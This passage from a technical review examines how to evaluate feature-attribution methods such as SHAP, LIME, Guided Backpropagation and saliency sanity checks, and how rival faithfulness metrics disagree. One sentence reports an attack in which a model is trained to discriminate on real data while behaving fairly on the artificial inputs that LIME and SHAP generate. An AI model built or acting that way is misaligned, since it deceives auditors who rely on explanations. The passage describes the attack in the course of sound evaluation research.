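If the highlighted hospital tag makes the engineer suspect that the model uses it to predict disease, she can paste the tag onto X-rays of healthy patients from another hospital. If the predicted probability of disease jumps, the model responds to the tag. Her evidence now comes from the intervention rather than the attribution, so the theorems about inferring behaviour from attributions alone no longer apply.

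The intervention can mislead her too. A tag pasted in the wrong place, or a black box drawn over a real one, may change the prediction just because it looks unnatural. She can check for this by making an equally unusual change elsewhere in the corner. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured this problem in text. When they replaced important words in film reviews with a marker for unknown words, at least 97% of the altered reviews were harder for a general-purpose version of Gemma to predict than 99% of the originals. When an editor filled the gaps with fluent text instead, the figure was 1% to 11%.

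The follow-up test also needs to differ from the attribution method. Some methods score a region by covering it and measuring the change in output. An engineer who checks such a score by covering the same region in the same way only repeats the measurement.

She could also remove the tags from the training images, retrain the model and see whether it does better on X-rays from another hospital. She should compare the two models' predictions, but be careful about comparing their attributions. Caraker and colleagues point out that when two features carry nearly the same information, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in a credit model, which one ranks higher can depend on the random seed used in training. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Outside confirmation of that figure would be useful, but the basic point follows from the models $s = a$ and $s = b$ above.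 If a feature drops in the ranking after retraining, it may still have been a real problem in the old model, and a close substitute may have taken its place in the new one.

An engineer's level of concern about a highlight should depend on how often the tool is wrong. In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 models, and 10% of them have a certain fault. The tool flags 60% of the faulty models and 30% of the sound ones.

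| | Faulty | Sound | Share that are faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | 60 | 270 | 18% |
| No flag | 40 | 630 | 6% |
| All models | 100 | 900 | 10% |

A flag raises the probability of a fault from 10% to about 18%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 6%. Most flags are false alarms. But if the company can run 330 follow-up tests, and those tests are always correct, testing the flagged models would find 60 faults, compared with about 33 if it chose models at random.

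The tool can't show that a model is free of faults, because it fails to flag 40 of the 100 faulty models. To reduce the share of unflagged models that are faulty from 6% to 1% with the same rate of false alarms, it would have to flag about 94% of faulty models. If the company can afford to test all 1,000 models directly, it should do that and ignore the flags.

The follow-up test provides most of the evidence that a model is faulty. If it detects 90% of faults and wrongly reports a fault in 5% of sound models, it would report about 54 real faults and 13.5 false ones among the 330 flagged models. A model that fails both tests would then have an 80% chance of being faulty, assuming the two tests make their mistakes independently.

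These results depend heavily on the rates. If only 1% of models had the fault, a flag would raise the probability of a fault to just 2%. If the tool flagged 60% of sound models as well as 60% of faulty ones, a flag would not change the probability at all. That is random guessing in the sense of Bilodeau and colleagues, since sensitivity of 0.6 and specificity of 0.4 add up to 1. The case for debugging therefore depends on evidence that the tool does better than this on the kind of model in question. Researchers can gather that evidence by planting faults in models and counting how often the tool finds them.

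### How to state a method's limits

An engineer can't allow for a method's limits if nobody has written them down. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution, but they don't present it as a standard the field has agreed on.

| Part of the checklist | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| The question | The model and the output to explain; what counts as a feature and how the display alters the scores; the baseline |
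| The method | How it represents an absent feature; the path or sampling plan; which mathematical properties it has; the approximation error and random seeds |
| The evidence | The result of a sanity check; one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; known failures that could apply |

One of their worked examples is a credit-risk model with 14 columns, explained with an exact version of SHAP, so there is no sampling error to report. The baseline is 1,000 samples from the training data. Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the entry on known failures warns that the scores understate their joint effect. A loan officer who reads this knows that a modest score for each feature is not a reason to dismiss both.

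The example also has an infidelity of 0.012, which is harder to use. Infidelity is a mean squared error and the output is a probability, so the typical error is about 11 percentage points. An error of that size could matter a lot for an applicant near the bank's cut-off, but it may be harmless for someone who only wants a list of columns to test. For debugging, it would be more useful to know how often the method misses a particular fault or raises a false alarm, but Sarpong and Commey don't include an item for these rates.

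Some limits can be quantified. Many versions of SHAP and LIME rely on random samples, so the top features can change from one run to the next. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use hypothesis tests to guarantee, with high probability, that the top-ranked features are the ones the method would pick without sampling error. An engineer with this guarantee knows that rerunning the method is unlikely to change her list, but she still doesn't know whether the listed features reveal a fault, since the guarantee covers only sampling error.

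Other limits concern what users shouldn't conclude. Haufe and colleagues showed that many methods give high scores to suppressor variables, so the documentation for a hospital's tool could state that a high score doesn't mean the feature is related to the disease. It should also state whether the tool is reliable only if the model's developer is honest. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which someone trains a model to discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. An outside auditor has reason to worry about this attack, but an engineer debugging her own model has little.

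### Deciding in advance what counts as good enough

Jacovi and Goldberg leave the definition of "sufficiently faithful" to future work. Critics can therefore object that if a method only has to be good enough for its purpose, its defenders can excuse any failure by changing the purpose. For example, if a tool misses wrong labels, they can say it was meant to detect reliance on backgrounds, and if it misses that too, they can say it was only meant to suggest ideas.

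To prevent this, the engineer has to commit herself before she looks at any maps. She should write down which fault she is looking for, how often the tool detects it and how often it raises a false alarm, and which follow-up test will settle the matter. For the hospital classifier, an illustrative plan might look like this:

- The fault is that the model uses the hospital tag to predict disease.
- The tool flags the model if more than 5% of the total attribution falls on the tag, averaged over 100 X-rays. In earlier trials on similar classifiers, this rule flagged 60% of models with the fault and 30% of models without it.
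- The follow-up test is to paste the tag onto 200 X-rays of healthy patients. An average rise of at least 5 percentage points in the predicted probability of disease confirms the fault.
- If there is no flag, the engineer records that the tool found nothing. She doesn't record that the model is free of the fault.

Each entry makes it harder to excuse the tool's failures. Because she has named the fault in the plan, she can't count a strange patch elsewhere in the image as a success. She can check the tool against the error rates, and if it flags only 35% of faulty models in the next trial, she should stop using it for this purpose. Because the follow-up test is fixed, she can't keep changing the tag's size or the choice of patients until the result agrees with the map.

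The error rates are the hardest part to get right. Rates from bird and dog photos may not hold for X-rays, and a planted tag may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident. If nobody has measured the rates on similar models, the engineer should note that in the plan and has no basis for calculating a figure like 18%.

Such a plan also sets a standard in advance, and Haufe and colleagues could accept much of it. They would still object to designing a method first and looking for uses afterwards, which is how most current methods came about. Unlike a fixed threshold, the plan rules out a method only for the use it fails at. If a method misses wrong labels, the engineer can still use it to look for hospital tags.

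Naming the fault beforehand has a drawback, because some of the most useful discoveries are faults nobody was looking for. An engineer checking for hospital tags may notice that the map highlights the edge of a metal implant. She shouldn't ignore it, but no trial has measured how accurate the tool is for implants, so the highlight is only a hypothesis. She should choose a new test for it and run that test on X-rays other than the ones that made her suspicious.

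## Whether there is one quantity to set a threshold on

A plan like the engineer's specifies one fault and one test for it. A fixed threshold has to work for every use, so its supporters need a metric on which a good score means the explanation is faithful, whatever its purpose. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are two common candidates, and they can give opposite results on a three-word text.

Suppose a classifier scores how likely a film review is to be positive, and the review contains the words A, B and C. The score depends on which words the tester keeps:

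| Words kept | ABC | AB | AC | BC | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

A and B are near-substitutes, like "superb" and "excellent". Either one alone brings the score to 0.78, and the two together only reach 0.80. C adds 0.15 whether or not A or B is present.

| Words selected | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
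| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| A and C | 0.02 | 0.17 |

If an explanation may select only one word, A is better on sufficiency and C is better on comprehensiveness. A passes and C fails if sufficiency must be at most 0.2, but the results are reversed if comprehensiveness must be at least 0.1. Neither result is a mistake, because A by itself nearly preserves the prediction, while deleting A hardly changes it since B is still there.

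Choosing the metric can therefore amount to choosing the attribution method. If an empty text scores 0.15, the Shapley values for words A, B and C are 0.325, 0.325 and 0.15, so C ranks last. Removing one word at a time lowers the score by 0.02, 0.02 and 0.15 respectively, so C ranks first.

A standard could require both cut-offs. No single word would pass, but both pairs in the table would. The two measures would still rank those pairs differently, since A and C scores better on sufficiency and A and B scores better on comprehensiveness. The full text would also pass, with a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.80, so the standard would need a limit on length too.

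### The choices inside a metric

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if they rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders for some model and input. They prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent. Their model has four features and a score of 20, and removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, an attribution selects its two highest-scoring features.

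| Attribution | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions is the best on one metric. The first matches every single-feature drop exactly, but its top two features are the worst selection on both other metrics. The model isn't unusual either, because adding a feature never lowers its score.

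To locate the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues write metrics in a common form that they call the faithfulness functional. For an explanation $e$,

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega)\right]$$

Here $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ the tester compares with the original, $\ell$ measures how well the model's response to each one fits the explanation, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines these measurements into one number. They rewrite eight existing metrics this way and show that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

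| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts as a good response | How results combine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infidelity | Random changes from a chosen distribution | The attribution predicts the drop | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random feature sets set to a baseline | Larger attribution sums go with larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | The score drops | One comparison |
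| AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) | Top features replaced, in growing sets | The score drops | Mean |
| PGI (prediction gap, important features) | Noise added to top features | The score changes in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored to a blurred image | The score is high | Mean |
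| PGU (prediction gap, unimportant features) | Noise added to the other features | The score stays the same | Mean |

A difference in any one column can change the result. Comprehensiveness and AOPC are both higher when the output drops, but AOPC averages over feature sets of several sizes. PGI is based on the size of the change, regardless of direction. In the earlier hospital model $x_1 - x_2$, deleting $x_2$ raised the output from 2 to 7. An explanation that selects $x_2$ therefore has a comprehensiveness of −5, which is very poor, whereas the absolute change, which PGI would use, is 5.

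Which attribution counts as more faithful also depends on how the test errors are combined. Suppose one attribution has errors of 0, 0, 0 and 0.4 on four tests, and another has an error of 0.25 on each. The first has the lower mean squared error, 0.04 against 0.0625, but the second has the smaller worst error. The worst error is what matters under the standard of Madsen and colleagues, because that standard limits the error on every intervention.

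### Badly measured or incompletely specified

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. An explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but a highlighted word doesn't settle whether the claim is "the prediction depends on this word" or "this word is enough for the prediction". They therefore reject the view that metrics disagree because they measure one quantity poorly. If that view were right, better metrics would eventually give supporters of a fixed threshold the number they need.

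Part of their argument is that the metrics must define different quantities because each rewritten metric matches its source exactly. This doesn't settle whether the metrics indicate the same underlying property, since different quantities can do so. The height of a column of mercury and the voltage across a sensor, for example, can both indicate temperature. The three-word review is stronger evidence against a single underlying quantity. The two metrics disagree even though every score in the review is known exactly, so better measurement could not reconcile them. Of the two precise claims about A, one is nearly true and the other is nearly false.

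Some differences between tests do fit the thermometer comparison, in which the tests are different ways of measuring one quantity. If two testers hide the same pixel, and one paints it grey while the other paints it a random colour, they may well be trying to measure the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this, and say that the choice of replacement for a removed feature can change either how a quantity is measured or which quantity is measured.

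Shanklin and colleagues also reject the possibility that researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. One researcher might require an explanation to match the model's internal computation, while another might only require it to predict the model's behaviour. They say all eight metrics share the second idea. But they admitted only metrics that access the model through its scores on the original and altered inputs, which ruled out any metric based on internal computation. Two networks could compute $2a + ab$ differently, one by multiplying $a$ by $2 + b$ and the other by adding $2a$ to $ab$. Every metric in the table would give an explanation the same score for both networks. Someone who wants explanations to reflect what Jacovi and Goldberg call the "true reasoning process" would want a metric that could distinguish the two.

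The claim is convincing for metrics of behaviour, which are all that Shanklin and colleagues apply it to. The wider dispute about the concept remains open, which makes it harder to set a fixed threshold.

Supporters of a threshold could agree on one quantity, for instance by defining every attribution as the drop in score when one feature alone is removed, and could then set a single cut-off for all methods. In the film review, though, "superb" and "excellent" would each have a certified attribution of 0.02, and a reader could easily conclude that neither word matters, even though deleting both lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.30. Shanklin and colleagues would instead choose which claim to test according to how the explanation will be used, and they try this on the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants.

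### How often metrics disagree in practice

Two metrics are rank non-equivalent if they order even one pair differently, so they could still agree on every other pair. Experiments have to show how common such disagreements are.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, trained an image classifier with ten classes and scored explanations for 10,000 test photos. They used four attribution methods, including SHAP and gradient times input, and added an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photo without using the classifier. One of their metrics, AOPC, measures how much the classifier's score drops as pixels are replaced, and they ran it in two orders. The score should drop quickly when they start with the pixels that the map ranks highest, and slowly when they start with the lowest-ranked.

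When the highest-ranked pixels were replaced first, either gradient times input or SHAP did best, depending on the replacement colour. When the lowest-ranked pixels were replaced first, gradient times input did worst, and the edge detector was among the best. A threshold on this second version of the test could therefore have certified the edge detector's output, which contains no information about the model. Tomsett and colleagues attribute part of the reversal to plain areas such as sky, which an edge detector ranks low. Replacing these areas with an average colour removes little that the classifier needs.

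The classifier's confidence also contributed. Gradient times input and SHAP give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, so removing those pixels should raise the probability of that class. But the classifier already gave 59% of the photos a probability above 0.99, which left almost no room for an increase. On the 1,600 photos with a probability of 0.8 or less, both methods did better than a random order.

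Tomsett and colleagues then checked whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order from one photo to the next. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the order never changes and 0 if it is random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. The lowest was 0.04, for a metric that correlates each pixel's attribution with the effect of changing that pixel alone.

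Low values don't necessarily mean the metric is flawed. One method may be better for images of frogs and another for images of ships, as we would expect on the graded view of faithfulness. Either way, a method's average score is poor evidence about the particular map a doctor is looking at.

For SHAP, the two orders of AOPC had a correlation of 0.77 across photos. Since a high value is good in one order and a low value is good in the other, the photos on which SHAP did well on one test tended to be the ones on which it did badly on the other. This is probably because some photos lose their score easily whichever pixels are removed. The single-pixel metric and AOPC with the highest-ranked pixels first are scored in the same direction, and their correlations ran from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the plain gradient. Even changing the replacement colour within one version of AOPC lowered the correlation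 to between 0.57 and 0.77.

These results all come from one classifier, and Tomsett and colleagues warn against generalizing from them. They recommend running the same checks on one's own model and data.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) compared three metrics on five tabular datasets, including credit records and spam emails. The first was PGI. The second, ablation, tracks how far the model's performance falls as the tester disturbs features in order of importance. The third, bottleneck distance, compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with that of the others. They tested the metrics on two forms of SHAP and on Integrated Gradients, with four baselines each, and on random scores.

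One test of faithfulness metrics used a logistic regression whose correct attributions were known, and shuffled those attributions among a growing share of the rows. A good metric's score should get steadily worse as more rows are shuffled, but only ablation's did. PGI didn't change steadily, and bottleneck distance was nearly the same with half the rows shuffled as with none.

Barr and colleagues conclude that there is little consensus among the metrics, but their lists of the three best explanations for each dataset support a milder conclusion. Ablation and PGI agree on the top three explanations and their order on all five datasets. Only bottleneck distance produces different lists, and it gives higher scores to explanations that resemble the other candidates. Barr and colleagues point out that it would probably favor a bad explanation if most of the candidates were bad. Ablation and PGI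 do differ elsewhere in the rankings, but the study's title overstates the evidence that metrics based on the model's responses disagree about which explanations are best.

The results of a single metric can depend heavily on its settings. PGI requires the tester to choose how many top features to disturb. On the spam data, which has 57 features, one baseline for Integrated Gradients came first when up to 11 features were disturbed, a second came first from 12 to 41, and a third came first above that. With one type of noise, random scores beat a real explanation. A cut-off on PGI would mean little without a fixed number of features and a fixed type of noise, and Barr and colleagues note that there is no theory for choosing the number of features.

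Agreement between metrics can also be misleading. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that metrics that remove pixels step by step tend to rank image explanations similarly to metrics that correlate attributions with the model's output. It warns of selection bias when a study uses only metrics with similar mechanisms. Passing several such tests may therefore be little more evidence of faithfulness than passing one.

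What matters most for a threshold is how often two metrics differ on whether to accept an explanation, but few studies report this. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports it for explanations that language models write in words, so the result may not carry over to attributions. On one set of common-sense questions, two pass-or-fail metrics disagreed in 48% of cases, averaged over four models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

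Work on graph neural networks, which treat data such as molecules as points joined by links, has reached similar conclusions. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) examined graph networks built to explain themselves and found limitations in both the networks and the metrics. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (ICLR conference, 2025), as described by Shanklin and colleagues, added adjustable parameters to the metrics, recommended choosing these to suit the task, and questioned whether faithfulness is always "a sensible design goal" for such networks.

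### Inputs unlike the training data

Most of these metrics delete or disturb features, and training does little to control how a model responds to the result. Return to the two measurements $a$ and $b$ that are equal for every patient on record, and suppose that a model has learned

$$s = a + 10(a - b)^2$$

The second term is 0 for every real patient, so nobody could notice it in ordinary use. At $a = b = 1$ the score is 1. If a tester sets $b$ to 0, the score jumps to 11, and if she sets $a$ to 0 instead, it jumps to 10. Her metric would almost entirely measure the model's behaviour on patients who don't exist. An engineer worried about corrupted records might want to measure that, but a doctor who sees only real patients would not.

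In 2019, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a way round this called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". As Tomsett and colleagues describe it, the tester computes a saliency map for every training image, overwrites the pixels it marks as most important, and trains a new model with the same structure on the altered images. If the maps picked out the right pixels, the new model should be much less accurate. Because the new model was trained on altered images, a fall in accuracy no longer reflects their being unfamiliar.

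But retraining produces a different model. Suppose the original is $s = a$, and an attribution correctly gives all the credit to $a$. ROAR deletes $a$ from the data, the new model learns to use $b$ instead, and accuracy stays the same, so the correct attribution looks worthless. ROAR measures how much the deleted features help predict the label beyond what the remaining features provide, but the original model may have relied on features that the remaining ones can replace. The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the label, because a dog-shaped hole in a photo still shows a dog.

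ROAR is further limited as a basis for a threshold because it gives a method one score over a whole dataset and can't score an individual explanation. Repeated retraining also takes a lot of compute, and Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their experiments for both reasons.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh keep the original model and have an editor rewrite the important words fluently. They report that the ranking of attribution methods was consistent across their three editors but differed considerably among cruder replacements, such as deleting words. How much fluency matters depends on the model. For the general-purpose version of Gemma, deleting the important words made between 20% and 81% of the reviews unusual, depending on which attribution method picked the words. For the version fine-tuned on the task, no replacement made more than 2.3% of them unusual.

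Counterfactual replacement makes the inputs more natural, but it tests a different claim about the words, because the editor is trying to reverse the label. If a tester deletes "superb" from a review that also contains "excellent", the review still looks positive, whereas changing "superb" to "dreadful" adds a word that counts against the positive label. So a word with a comprehensiveness of only 0.02 might still be a good place to start a rewrite.

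Testing attributions with translations avoids altered inputs. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) gave multilingual models the same sentences in English and four other languages, matched up the words, and correlated their attributions. The average correlation ranged from nearly 0 to 0.72, depending on the attribution method and how its raw numbers were turned into one score per word. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores barely differed across the same methods (standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the translation test), and the two metrics ranked different methods first.

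Zaman and Belinkov conclude that unnatural inputs obscure the real differences between methods. That may be right, but the three standard deviations aren't directly comparable, because a correlation and a drop in probability are on different scales. Consistency across languages also doesn't establish faithfulness. A method that always highlighted the longest noun would probably do well on the translation test, whatever the model was doing.

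### Where a number would come from

Even with the metric and the altered inputs settled, someone has to pick the cut-off, and they could start from the score that random explanations get. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) uses a related idea to judge the metrics themselves. It defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that, given two explanations of which one is more faithful, the metric ranks that one higher. In practice the study compared real explanations with random ones, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness came out best, according to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023). Those two metrics disagree about the film review, so telling explanations from noise is evidently much easier than ranking two reasonable explanations.

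Scoring better than random is also a weak test of an explanation. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP had an average faithfulness correlation of 0.63 on a dataset of Californian house prices and 0.29 on one of wine quality, while LIME had 0.71 and 0.31. Random attributions scored about 0, so all four results are far above chance. The scores give no reason to prefer a cut-off of 0.5, which would accept both methods for houses and reject both for wine, over a cut-off of 0.2, which would accept both for both datasets, or the reverse.

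A threshold could also be based on a significance test, which may seem less arbitrary. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran such tests on the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of features from a long list, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one readable idea. The list here had 32,768 features, taken from a middle layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

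Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to a probe's output. They then raised 116 features in GPT-2, one at a time, and measured how much this changed the gap between the model's scores for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The rank correlation between the size of the SHAP score and the size of this change was 0.256 for one probe and 0.279 for the other. Both correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

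So the relation is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak. If the data are normally distributed, a correlation of this size means that SHAP ranks the more influential of two randomly chosen features higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. SHAP did not significantly predict whether raising a feature would favour "wonderful" or "awful" (correlations of −0.054 and −0.157).

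Significance also depends on how many features the researchers test. With 116 features, a correlation must be about 0.18 to be significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 features, 0.06 is enough, and with all 32,768, about 0.01 is enough. A threshold based on significance would therefore become easier to pass as researchers tested more features, even if the explanations were no better.

The correlations could be weak even if SHAP explained the probes accurately, because SHAP was applied to the probes while the interventions changed GPT-2. For the simpler probe, which was linear, the Shapley values were exact. A probe can pick up information about sentiment that GPT-2 doesn't use when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful", so SHAP scores that are perfectly faithful to the probe can be nearly useless for predicting GPT-2's behavior. Similarly, ProPublica's model of COMPAS could match COMPAS's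 scores using different features.

The linear probe's weights did better on direction than SHAP, with a correlation of 0.410. A weight measures how a small increase in the feature would change the probe's output, and the intervention also increased the feature. SHAP multiplies the weight by the feature's difference from its average, and over many sentences those differences largely cancel out.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, the attributions ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't about 79% of the time. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, the figure was 52%. With a threshold of 70%, the attributions would pass the first test and fail the second.

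A threshold can also be based on a decision, as it was for the bank's loans, but then it applies only to the question asked. Suppose a site labels a film review positive when its score is above 0.5. For the three-word review, attributions of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.15 correctly predict that the label would stay positive if A were removed. They also predict a score of 0.91 without both A and B, but the actual score is 0.30, so the label changes.

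## Whether sanity checks can be scored like benchmarks

Supporters of a fixed standard could base it on a sanity check, which is simpler than a faithfulness metric. If saliency maps are meant to show what a network has learned, a method fails when its maps stay the same after that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea. Other researchers have since turned one of them into a score for ranking methods, which is much harder to defend than using it to reject methods that fail.

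### Destroying what a network has learned

In the model randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues started with a trained classifier and computed a saliency map for a photo. They replaced the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and computed the map again. They repeated this for each layer below until no learned weights were left. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the others unchanged.

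"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized its largest classifier, Inception v3, in 17 stages. Inception v3 recognizes objects in photos from the ImageNet collection. The paper also used smaller networks that recognize handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

In the label randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label more than 95% of the time. Such a network can only memorize its training images, so it does no better than guessing on new ones. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

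The team measured how similar the two maps were in four ways: with SSIM, with a comparison of their edges, and with Spearman rank correlation both with and without the signs of the scores. The team also tested GradCAM, which makes a coarse heat map from the activity of the network's last convolutional layer, weighted by gradients. Guided GradCAM, another method tested, multiplies that map by the Guided Backpropagation map. A third, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

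| Method | Effect of randomizing the weights | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | The map changed | Pass |
| GradCAM | The map changed, but SSIM stayed high | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | The signs changed, but the bird's outline stayed visible | Mixed |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | Almost none | Fail |

Label randomization gave similar results. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In another example, a model estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray. The Guided Backpropagation maps from the trained model and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

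Every method ignores some changes to the model or the data, and Adebayo and colleagues reject a method only if it ignores a change that matters for the task. An edge detector ignores the network, so it is useless for debugging the network, but it can still be good at detecting edges. They also allow that a map that ignores the weights could be informative about the network's architecture. They hoped to encourage more rigorous evaluation and did not want the paper read as "a verdict on existing methods". Their argument can be used to rule out methods for a given task, but not to rank the methods that remain.

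### Why Guided Backpropagation barely changes

A hypothetical network takes two pixels of a photo as input, one on the outline of a bird and one in the plain sky. It has two hidden ReLU units, both active on this photo. The first gives the outline pixel a weight of 4 and the sky pixel a weight of 1. The second gives them weights of 3 and 2. The output adds the two units with weights of 2 and −1. A tester then replaces these two output weights with random ones.

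| Output weights | Gradient (outline, sky) | Guided Backpropagation (outline, sky) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned: 2 and −1 | (5, 0) | (8, 2) |
| Random: −3 and 4 | (0, 5) | (12, 8) |

Changing the output weights changes where the two units' contributions to the gradient cancel, so the gradient shifts entirely from the outline to the sky. Guided Backpropagation blocks the negative signal, so it drops one unit and keeps a positive multiple of the other. Both units weight the outline more heavily than the sky, so Guided Backpropagation does too whenever at least one output weight is positive.

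Something similar happens in large networks. A ReLU is active only when its patch of the image roughly matches the pattern in its weights, so the patterns of the active units tend to resemble the image. Guided Backpropagation multiplies these patterns by positive numbers and adds them up, and the result looks like the image too. The upper layers mostly affect the sizes of those numbers. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), cited by Adebayo and colleagues, found in a theoretical analysis that the method partly reconstructs its input and that, under certain conditions, random weights make no difference to this.

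Gradient times input keeps the bird's outline for a different reason, which is that it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. Suppose four pixels have brightness 10, 8, 2 and 1, and every gradient is either 1 or −1. The scores might be (10, −8, 2, −1) before randomization and (−10, −8, 2, 1) after it. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 1 if the signs are ignored and −0.2 if they are kept, so whether the method passes depends on whether the user pays attention to the signs. A doctor who sees a heat map of absolute values gets the same picture from a trained network and a random one.

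### From a veto to a score

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers now use the model randomization test as a metric. They measure how similar the original map is to the map at each stage of randomization, and count a faster fall in similarity as greater faithfulness. The area under the similarity curve gives a single score for each method. Hedström also led the development of Quantus, a software toolkit that calculates this score along with many other metrics. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists randomization and faithfulness as two of the toolkit's six groups of metrics.

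Hedström and colleagues attribute to the 2018 study the idea that an explanation method is better the faster its map changes as a network's weights are randomized. The argument for rejecting methods whose maps don't change doesn't support that idea. A trained network and a partly randomized one each have a correct map, and those two maps may have much in common. If their similarity is 0.4, a method that produces maps with a similarity of 0.1 has changed its map too much.

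Papers that introduce new methods often use the randomization test to support them. *SUNY* (2023) uses maps for one example image to conclude that its method passes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity after randomization as a sign that its maps show what the model actually uses, but low similarity doesn't establish this. A program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and print the resulting noise as a saliency map. Changing any weight would change the whole map, so the program would pass even though its maps contained no usable information about the model.

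The test may also not distinguish between the methods being compared. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method passed when the researchers randomized all the weights of a simple network. Failures have also led to general verdicts on methods. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites the 2018 results and concludes that methods such as Guided Backpropagation can't effectively help users understand how a model behaves.

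### The choice of task

That verdict may depend on the images that Adebayo and colleagues used. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a correct map of that network would then highlight the digit too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the test because it affects both what the trained network learns and which images the tester explains. ImageNet photos may have the same problem, since they often show one centred object.

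They designed tasks for which the trained network and the random one should have different maps:

- In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to detect whether a digit was complete.
- In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the added shape, and both reached 99% accuracy.
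- In a third, they put two small photos next to each other, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the photo that came from a chosen group of five classes, which included espresso. The trained network was right about 77% of the time.

For the third task, a random network's maps highlighted both photos, while the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso. This was true of both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

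The two-unit network above suggests how Guided Backpropagation could succeed here. If the units that respond to the baboon have mostly negative output weights, the method blocks them and the baboon disappears from the map. It can leave out a whole object this way even if it ranks the pixels within an object poorly. So the method does depend on the learned weights to some extent, and an engineer could use it to find out which of two objects matters.

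Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by looking at examples, the kind of evidence the 2018 study warned about. Their tasks also don't show that Guided Backpropagation is safe for ordinary photos. An engineer comparing two ImageNet classifiers still has good reason to reject a method that gives her nearly the same map for both. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on it. But they worry that nearly every method may pass when testers apply this principle carefully, and they suggest comparing methods on the specific task instead.

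### What remains after randomization

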